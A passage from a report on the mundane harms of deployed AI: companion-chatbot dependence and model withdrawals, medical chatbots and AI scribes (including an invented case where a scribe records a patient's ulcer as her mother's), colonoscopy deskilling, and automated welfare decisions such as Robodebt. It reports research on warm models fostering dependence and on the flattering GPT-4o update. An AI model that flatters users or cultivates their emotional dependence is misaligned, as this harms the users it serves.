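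None of these trials lasted as long as Neil's winter. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. In the second survey, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers think that lost human contact explains much of the link between chatbot involvement and lower well-being. But they measured chatbot use and human contact in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also did not take the second survey.

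Together, these studies indicate that Neil's withdrawal from the quiz is possible but not typical. They also show how large the habit-change test would have to be. If the number of weekly meetings varies between people with a standard deviation of three, a difference of half a meeting is 0.17 standard deviations, and the test needs about 580 people in each group to detect it. Detecting an effect of 0.10, like that in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, would need 1,600 in each, though surveying the same people repeatedly can reduce the number.

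### When the provider changes or withdraws it

Kirk and colleagues have come closest to measuring how dependence begins. They adjusted a language model's inner workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and faster with the warm versions. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for emotional or social health. User ratings of single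 replies, like those behind the flattering GPT-4o update, would reflect the early appeal but not these later effects.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. Some of that was probably politeness, since people also said goodbye to the coldest version. But the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as among people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once.

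In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, which amounted to a much larger, uncontrolled version of Neil's March. Users began protesting within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the following week under the hashtag #keep4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, about 13 per cent expressed practical dependence on it, and some expressed both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning.

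These percentages describe posts from 381 accounts whose owners chose to protest in public, so they are weak evidence of how common such feelings were among users. The second withdrawal gave a better indication of scale. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. By the time it was retired, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. A company that looks only at the percentage could easily treat such a group as negligible.

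Some of them were still campaigning to save GPT-4o in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could keep it without the company having to run it. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protesters wanted continued access, but also questioned whether the newer models were an adequate replacement and whether OpenAI had managed the changes reasonably.

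There is a case for withdrawing GPT-4o, because OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over it. If a model encourages dependence, keeping it available may deepen the harm. But removing it abruptly hurts people who are already dependent, and events in China show that rules against dependence do not prevent that harm. New regulations that forbid services to induce emotional dependence took effect there on 15 July 2026. The same day, at least two large chat platforms removed the humanlike companions their users had made. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people who had lost a companion. A restaurant owner in Shandong used to message hers when she finished work at about one in the morning, and had told nobody about the relationship. She sent it a last message and got a notice that it no longer existed. A graduate student could not transfer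 her conversations because somebody else had created the character she talked to.

Neil's provider could therefore decide before launch how much notice to give, how long to run the old version beside the new one, and whether users can take their conversations with them. The dependence test would help it make these decisions. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) proposes a similar study for robots, with a deployment long enough for the novelty to wear off, a record of contact, a planned interruption and a question about whether the relationship matters. A provider would have to tell participants about the interruption in advance and have someone for them to call.

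If 5 per cent of people would report a bad week anyway, a team would also need about 900 people in each half of the test to measure the difference to within 2 percentage points. That is expensive for a small company, but a difference of 2 points among a million users means 20,000 more people who lose sleep, meals or work when the service changes. Without the test, the provider would learn about them from users' protests.

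### What designers foresaw

Designers had been imagining unwelcome devices in the home for years, especially for older people. Thomas, the widower in Superflux's *Uninvited Guests*, plays tricks on the devices that monitor him. Ng, Lee and Wu (2022), in *Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction*, group him with similar characters, including a stubborn father who refuses to wear monitoring technology. They observe that these strong-minded characters value their autonomy and win back control in the end. Such stories showed how well-meaning relatives might monitor older people and how those people might get round it. They also raised the question of whether the monitoring benefits the older person or the person watching, which a product team may skip.

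Ng and colleagues invented a care robot called Rumii to explore family duty in Singapore. Members of the public saw mock news articles about a $500 government grant towards its $9,000 price, then a shopping page that offered it as a Chinese New Year gift for ageing parents. The page asked whether they would buy one and how it might affect their relationship with their parents. One article mentioned critics' fears that families would "outsource" their elderly to robots. Zhao and colleagues later tested a related worry with ChatGPT, that a machine's help can replace human contact. The 56 people who responded to the Rumii study were mostly aged 25 to 34, and none was over 64, so they were possible buyers rather than people likely to receive the robot soon.

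Thomas cannot get rid of his devices, so his story does not cover the problem GPT-4o's users faced, which was losing a product they wanted to keep. A story about resistance has little room for someone like Neil, who likes the product, and so it cannot show what happens when the maker takes it away. Rumii's shopping page stops even earlier, at the decision to buy. Designers have come closer to the problem, for example in the film about smart devices that develop dementia as they age, and Ted Chiang's story about digital pets whose maker goes bankrupt describes it almost exactly. The experts who reviewed the AI toy also expected children to grieve if its maker discontinued it. A team can fill this gap with little effort by adding to every household scenario the day the provider switches the product off.

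## Advice, record-keeping and skill in the clinic

A person at home usually deals with one product at a time, but in a clinic the same fact may pass from a patient to a doctor, a piece of software and a pharmacist. Each person may rely on someone else to check it. The newer software includes AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for the doctor to sign.

### Yvonne's ulcer

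Yvonne is 58 and cooks at a primary school. She had a stomach ulcer years ago while she was working in Malta, but it was never recorded in her medical records in her home country. Ibuprofen and similar anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause ulcers and make old ones bleed.

> On Sunday night Yvonne asked the chatbot on her phone if a swollen knee at 58 meant arthritis. *Quite possibly,* it wrote, and it suggested rest, ice and ibuprofen, *if that's suitable for you*. She had some ibuprofen in the drawer. On Tuesday she told Dr Rao she'd been taking it, then remembered that she probably shouldn't, because she'd had a stomach ulcer in Malta and her mum had often had them too. Dr Rao told her to stick to paracetamol and showed her some exercises. She looked at Yvonne the whole time instead of typing, and the note was on the screen before Yvonne had her coat on. Dr Rao read it at ten to one,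 with six others, and signed it. Yvonne looked it up on the bus. *Knee pain, 3 weeks. Advised paracetamol and exercises. FH: stomach ulcer (mother).* She saw *stomach ulcer* and was pleased that somebody had finally written it down. In November the knee swelled up again, and she filled in the surgery's online form. *Has anything changed since your last appointment?* Nothing had, except that the paracetamol wasn't helping. A locum read the note and sent a prescription for naproxen to the chemist. Ten days later Yvonne rang to ask if the tablets were supposed to give her stomach ache. When the surgery's pharmacist asked whether she had ever had an ulcer, Yvonne said it was in her notes.

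FH stands for family history. The scribe merged two people's ulcers into one and gave it to Yvonne's mother.

The chatbot could have asked about ulcers before it suggested ibuprofen, but it left Yvonne to work out what "suitable" meant. Dr Rao could have caught the scribe's mistake when she signed the note, but she had heard Yvonne correctly and filled in from memory what the note lacked. She also knew that patients can read their notes, but Yvonne read hers only to see whether the ulcer was mentioned. The locum had a note signed by a colleague and a patient who reported no change. The chemist would have checked naproxen against Yvonne's allergies and other medicines, which would not have revealed an ulcer recorded as her mother's.

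Extra checks add less protection than they seem to when the checkers miss the same errors. In an invented example, three people each catch 80 per cent of the errors in a note. If they miss errors independently, 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three, but if they all miss the same ones, 20 per cent do.

A team could derive these tests from the story.

| Stage | Test | The product fails if |
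|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's advice | Give 720 volunteers a card describing Yvonne's knee and her old ulcer. Half ask the chatbot in their own words, and half use whatever they would normally use at home | The chatbot does not significantly reduce the share who would take ibuprofen |
| The scribe's note | Play the software 3,000 acted consultations in which a patient mentions an illness and a relative who had the same one | Any note omits the patient's own illness |
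| The doctor's signature | Ask 50 doctors to hold acted consultations and sign the notes at their usual pace, with an error planted in one note in ten | They sign more than a fifth of the planted errors |

With 360 people in each group, the first test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 40 to 30 per cent. The planted errors in the last test must stay in a practice system, where they cannot reach a real patient's record. Without using AI, the surgery could also add a question about ulcers to its online form, to be answered before anyone prescribes an anti-inflammatory.

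### What people do with a chatbot's advice

The first test uses volunteers because a trial showed how little a model's medical knowledge can help the person consulting it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for the trial between August and October 2024 and reported the results in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in *Nature Medicine*.

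Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

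The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

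People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as those with a chatbot, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario. Participants left out at least half of these correct suggestions when they gave their own answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. Choosing among the suggestions was also hard, because a conversation included about two possible conditions on average and only a third of them were correct. Small differences in wording could change the advice greatly. Two people described nearly the same symptoms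 of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual checks before a release would have missed this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and in several cases a model scored over 80 per cent while its users scored under 20. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find it hard to choose the right action in, and did not predict where people would fail to name a relevant condition.

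The participants were paid £2.25 to act, and the models they used are now outdated. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, and they don't know whether stronger models will help real users or only widen the gap between the information in a model and what its users learn from it. A model that prompted Yvonne for information about her stomach before suggesting a painkiller would remove one cause of failure. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the percentages can't be applied to today's chatbots, but a company could run the same experiment on its own product.

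Medical training does not remove the problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of doctors using a language model for open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. GPT-4 is even older than the models in the British trial.

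### Why stronger diagnosis answers a different question

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system described in *Science* on 22 October 2026, is an example of recent progress in diagnostic AI. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), one language model plays five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor the cost and review the work.

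In one simulated case, a patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems and gave a vague mix of causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's earlier gastric bypass and low-fruit diet, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent against 47 per cent. IT之家 (2026), in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, points out that the comparison for the hard cases left out the specialists who would normally handle them. Much of the improvement came from the underlying models, which other companies' products can also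 use.

The simulation measures whether a system can ask good questions and reach the right diagnosis when accurate answers are available, whereas the British trial measured whether an ordinary person knew what to do after talking to a chatbot. MAI-DxO may well solve part of that problem, because it asks for information that a patient might not think to volunteer. But Yvonne had forgotten about her ulcer until she was sitting in front of Dr Rao, and the simulation doesn't test for such lapses because its answers come from a case file. It also ends with the diagnosis, before a patient has to act on it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a study with an American medical centre in which real patients will use the system.

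Researchers have begun testing AI diagnosis on real cases, but the results depend on the quality of the records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. The tests included real emergency department cases. In one, the model found a history of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suggested that lupus explained the symptoms. If a scribe had attributed the lupus to the patient's mother, even an excellent model would have been less likely to reach the right diagnosis.

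### How often scribes get details wrong

Dr Rao has good reasons to use a scribe. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), an account from a heart clinic, reports that eye contact with patients improved immediately and that documentation time per visit fell by about 30 per cent. The clinic's software also made mistakes that a human note-taker would be unlikely to make. It transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, as the Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun. One draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer.

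A doctor would probably notice plant care in a list of medicines. The chemotherapy advice is more dangerous because it looks like it belongs in a medical note.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound on simulated conversations about patients' medicines, and compared the results with a human's notes. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details (2 per cent) wrong, recording 36 incorrectly and omitting 10. It got nine dates of birth wrong, swapped one ingredient of a combined medicine for a different drug, and wrote "nil known" for the allergies of someone allergic to prawns.

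At an error rate of 2% per detail, about a third of notes with 20 details would contain at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>). In practice, errors probably cluster in notes of difficult conversations, so the share of notes with an error would be lower.

Published rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears* (2025) cites studies that found hallucinations (invented content) at rates of around 1 to 3 per cent, but notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. Everything in Yvonne's note is true, since her mother did have ulcers, so it would count as an error only in a study that included omissions.

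Omissions are common enough that they should be counted separately from other errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six AI scribes for primary care and found that all of them left out information. None consistently produced error-free transcripts or notes.

Some safety figures also depend on checks by the same people who missed the errors. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) followed the introduction of a scribe in a medical group, where clinicians checked random samples of their own notes. Hallucinations and omissions were infrequent but did occur, so the clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note before submitting it. Dr Rao would have passed her own note in such an audit for the same reason she signed it. An independent reviewer with a recording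 of the consultation would have been more likely to notice that the note omitted the ulcer.

A fair assessment must also compare the scribe's notes with those doctors write without it. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) points out that existing documentation in intensive care is also prone to errors, especially omissions. If Dr Rao had typed the note herself, she might have left out the ulcer because she had already dealt with it by recommending paracetamol. A hospital should therefore run the same acted consultations with and without the scribe and count the errors that remain after the doctor has signed each note.

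That comparison has to include the doctor signing the note, because reading a draft is a different task from writing one. According to *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology, AI-drafted notes read fluently but can contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment. Sánchez describes studies in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and another in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's bad advice. None of these studies involved signing notes, but they give a team good reason not to assume that a doctor's review will catch the software's errors.

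The largest published rollout the heart clinic mentioned covered more than 300,000 consultations in ten weeks. If one signed note in 1,000 left out an important illness, more than 300 notes would contain this mistake, and most of the patients would have no reason to look for it.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

A doctor who gets used to AI help may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

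Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

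The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the decline could be anywhere from slight to severe. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, about as often as before.

Because the study was observational, something other than the AI may have caused the decline. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media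 Centre (2025), also points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra work may have left doctors more tired or rushed.

Later studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

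| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on a system that did not help them. For the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, since their last phase came on average about two years after their first examination in the study. Some also performed very few examinations in that phase.

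A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors worked both with and without AI over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. This counts against a general loss of skill, though gains from three years of practice could again hide a small loss.

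Even if the Polish result is correct, patients could be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the rate rises by 8 points with the AI on and falls by 6 with it off, patients benefit on average as long as the AI is on for more than 43 per cent of examinations (6 ÷ 14). But the doctors in those trials may already have lost some skill, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. If their unaided rate had already fallen by 6 points, the real gain would be 2 points, and the AI would have to be on for more than 75 per cent of examinations (6 ÷ 8).

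A hospital could check whether its doctors are losing skill by keeping some days without AI and tracking the detection rate on those days. It would need about 1,200 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 28 to 23 per cent. Collecting that many from one doctor would take too long, so hospitals would have to pool their doctors' figures.

### What a story could have suggested

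Someone writing a mundane scenario could have thought of several of these failures without any data. Anyone who has remembered another symptom after leaving a surgery could imagine a patient giving a chatbot an incomplete account. A receptionist could describe a doctor signing seven notes before lunch. Loss of skill is an old worry about automation, and a writer could imagine a doctor who searches less carefully because the software usually marks where to look.

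Existing design fiction about clinical AI can stop before the everyday failure begins. *Adaptive LLM Agents* (Singh and Von Mammen, 2025) presents three scenarios about a mental-health companion that adjusts to how far people have accepted their illness. In one, the software detects repeated signs of hopelessness in messages from Riya, who is 17, and recommends that her school's counselling service consider contacting her. The story ends there. A mundane version would also show who opens the recommendation on a Friday afternoon, and whether that person assumes that Riya's parents have seen it too.

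Another scenario involves a harm that an accuracy test would miss. Jonas uses the companion through his employer, which shows managers anonymous usage statistics. Staff gradually come to feel that they should use it and appear resilient. None of the companion's replies to Jonas is faulty, so counting bad replies would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a count of scribe errors would include the ulcer missing from Yvonne's note, but not that she read the note and was reassured by it.

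Stories would have helped much less with the comparisons. A writer could have imagined a patient misusing a chatbot, but could not have known that people with chatbots would name relevant conditions less often than people left to their usual methods, or that exam questions and simulated patients would predict these results poorly. A writer might also have invented a scribe's error that confused mother and daughter, but probably not the one about plant care, and could not have said how often either would happen.

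Colonoscopy is the clearest example of this limit. A scenario about a doctor who gets worse at spotting adenomas would be equally convincing whether the Polish decline reflected lost skill or a busy winter. It could still have prompted the four centres to plan how to tell the difference before they switched the AI on, by recording inspection times and workloads from the start.

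## Automated decisions in the welfare office

Claimants can't ignore a decision about their benefits the way patients can ignore a chatbot's advice, because the office that makes the decision also controls the money. Most claimants learn about these decisions by letter. The letter below is a diegetic prototype set in 2028, from an invented office whose software searches bank records for unreported earnings.

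### Lorraine's letter

> Household Support Office
> 9 May 2028
>
> Dear Ms Beck,
>
> You earned £230.00 from self-employment between 3 and 14 April. You did not tell us about this work. The money came in 23 payments of £10.00 from 23 customers. Please sign in to your account by 23 May and upload an invoice for each payment. If you agree with the amount, you do not need to do anything. If we do not hear from you, we will treat £230.00 as your usual monthly earnings from 1 June. Your benefit goes down by 55p for every £1 you earn. We send this letter automatically. It does not need a signature.

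The story follows the letter to a caseworker and then to an appeal.

> Twenty-three people at the garden centre each sent Lorraine £10 for Sandra's leaving present, a bird bath. The benefits system counted the money as earnings, and the website asked for invoices. Lorraine sent a photo of the receipt and got an email thanking her for her invoice. In June her payment was £126.50 short. Imran, who had forty of these cases to clear by Friday, opened the photo and saw the mistake straight away. He could change the amount but couldn't enter zero, so he entered the £224 on the receipt, typed *leaving present, not income* in the notes and went on to the next case. Lorraine got £3.30 back and a message thanking her for correcting her earnings. A volunteer at the library found her the appeal form. In October a woman from the appeals panel became the first person to ring her, and asked what the payments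 were for. The call took about four minutes. The other £616, covering five months of deductions, came in November, and Lorraine paid her sister back. When Keith retired in the spring, she agreed to do the collection as long as everyone brought cash.

Because of the letter's sentence about doing nothing, a team has to decide whether silence counts as agreement. The request for invoices shows that nobody planned for money that isn't income. The letter also gives no phone number.

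Imran understood the mistake within seconds but had no way to correct it, and an auditor who found Lorraine's case would see his name beside the £224. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes workers in similar positions in American social work, home healthcare and school teaching. They seldom help to design the AI tools they work with, often cannot refuse to use them, and tend to get the blame when the tools fail.

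Suppose the office has 500,000 claimants and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, or 5,000 people. If it also correctly flags 8,000, and everyone flagged gets a letter, 38 per cent of the letters are wrong (5,000 ÷ 13,000). An official could still truthfully tell a minister that the software wrongly flags only one claimant in a hundred. At 20 minutes a case, sorting out the wrong letters would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one caseworker.

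Before sending any letters, the office could run the software on 3,000 invented bank statements that include collections, shared bills and refunds, and count how often it records these payments as earnings. It could also give the letter to 50 claimants and ask them to report that the money was a present, which none of them would be able to do on Lorraine's website.

### Comic strips about a housing list

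Lorraine's letter is invented, but researchers in the United States have made similar material from real cases. They studied a tool that one county uses to decide who gets scarce housing first. The tool uses an applicant's records from county databases to predict whether three things will happen within a year if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking. It then gives the person a score from 1 to 10, which determines which waiting list they join.

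The county made the change because officials worried that its old questionnaire would retraumatise people by asking whether they had exchanged sex for money or run drugs for someone.

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of the tool. The researchers used comicboarding, in which participants help to complete a comic strip, because many homeless people have difficulty reading. Each of the eight strips covered one stage in developing an AI system and ended in a blank panel with a question. The researchers revealed what the county had done only after the participant had answered. They met 21 people one at a time: four county workers, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless.

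Participants without AI expertise found specific faults in the tool, although the county had doubted that they could say anything useful about it. One county worker described a man who visited the emergency room every week until he moved into a tent. His health was probably worse after that, but he would appear from his records to need less help. Another worker had met a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored three. A supervisor passed on the developers' advice not to ask "what's in the sausage". Staff could run an alternative assessment, but managers discouraged it. They could also file a special request, but that depended on one worker's persistence.

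In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) returned to the same tool after more than three years of use, this time starting with its failures. Two local service providers, who became co-authors, collected 45 accounts of people the tool had harmed. The team grouped the accounts by cause, compared the groups with published lists of AI failures, and settled on seven types of failure. It then invented a case for each type, which protected the people in the original accounts, and drew it as a four-panel comic. Each card ended with a question, such as what could be done to help the characters.

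| Failure on the card | What it means for a housing list |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Knowing who is at risk does not show which help would work |
| The tool measures a poor stand-in for need | People who avoid hospitals look healthy |
| The training data does not match real use | Someone from another county has no local records |
| Some outcomes defy prediction | A person's situation can change overnight |
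| The tool works worse for some groups | Their scores are less reliable |
| Nobody can effectively challenge a score | A mistaken score stands |
| People adapt to the measure | The score stops reflecting need |

Twenty-two people took part, mostly in small workshops. Eleven had experience of homelessness, eight were frontline workers or service providers, and three were policy advocates. The researchers kept these groups apart so people could speak freely, and carried some ideas from one group to the next on extra cards. They also supplied nine cards with possible remedies, because they feared open brainstorming would produce ideas nobody could carry out.

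Many of the participants' proposed remedies were practical. Some homeless people avoid hospitals but accept treatment from medical teams on the street, so one worker wanted street visits to count the same as hospital visits. Others suggested a space for written accounts beside the numbers, a way for outreach workers to present evidence that a low score is wrong, and regular calls from the county to check whether anything has changed. An advocate wanted impact assessments or audits before the county buys a tool. Some participants rejected the premise and said the money should go to shelters, hospitals and staff.

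The workers had already found ways around the tool. Some had written their own assessment sheet, and others brought doubtful scores to regular case conferences. One told people with low scores that too many others were waiting. This was kinder than saying they did not qualify, but it may also hide the tool's mistakes, because applicants who think the problem is the queue have no reason to challenge their scores.

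Participants felt that the cards helped them understand why the tool failed, but the study had no comparison group to show whether a plain discussion would have worked as well. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the cards could not reveal failures nobody had yet noticed. Their stories came from harm that had already happened, so they are better evidence than Lorraine's letter that such failures occur, but they came too late to help the people in the 45 accounts.

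The team has since started to work earlier in the process. According to the Block Center for Technology and Society's *CommunityAI*, the team used the same approach with a mental health charity in New Jersey to design PeerCoPilot, a chatbot that helps support workers with tasks such as checking which benefits a client can claim. The team had less influence over the county's tool, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they could do little to influence decisions the county made in private.

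### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme can be used to test whether a mundane scenario would have helped, because a Royal Commission later established what officials knew and when. The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. It compared what benefit recipients had reported earning with what their employers had told the tax office. Staff had previously used the same kind of data-matching to choose about 20,000 files a year to check by hand. Robodebt was meant to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

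The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the software produced a debt. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the earnings total reported by the employer evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole financial year.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The scheme averages this to $500 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (these rates are invented), she appears to have been overpaid $175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or $2,275 in all. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the bill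 to $2,502.50, although she owes nothing.

This case was not unusual. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who reported to the commission, notes that averaging suits people with steady earnings. It is unlikely to be accurate for many part-time workers, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The letters made the problem worse. Officials left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme covered earnings from up to five years earlier. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual total because it was correct, but were not warned that the software would then average it. Many others never replied, often because they had moved house. In the 2015 pilots, only about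 40 per cent made contact. At that rate, 3,000 of the 5,000 households in Lorraine's example would lose money before they had made contact.

Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and the Australian broadcaster SBS reports that the government recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the royal commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

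### The warnings officials had

Lorraine's letter omits a phone number and treats silence as agreement. Both details come from Robodebt, so they don't prove that a writer in 2015 would have thought of them. Officials did not need a story to know that averaging was unreliable. The table draws on the commission's overview and on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

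| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Another department continued to develop the plan |
| 2014 | That department's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | The plan went ahead |
| Early 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the law would need to change | The Cabinet proposal said that it would not, and left out the word "averaging" |
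| 2015 | Most people in the pilots did not make contact | The full scheme started without a proper evaluation |
| Early 2017 | Public complaints made the unfairness clear | The government attacked its critics in the media |

Some staff had also objected. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, names an assistant director who was uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A colleague shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases. But the scheme did not end until 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

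The department had already found Robodebt's main fault, and a small test would have been enough to expose it. Given the 95 per cent figure, anyone who recalculated 20 averaged debts by hand could have expected to get a different amount for about 19 of them. That check would have taken an afternoon, whereas finding the fault behind Derek's missing tablets might take 30,000 test runs.

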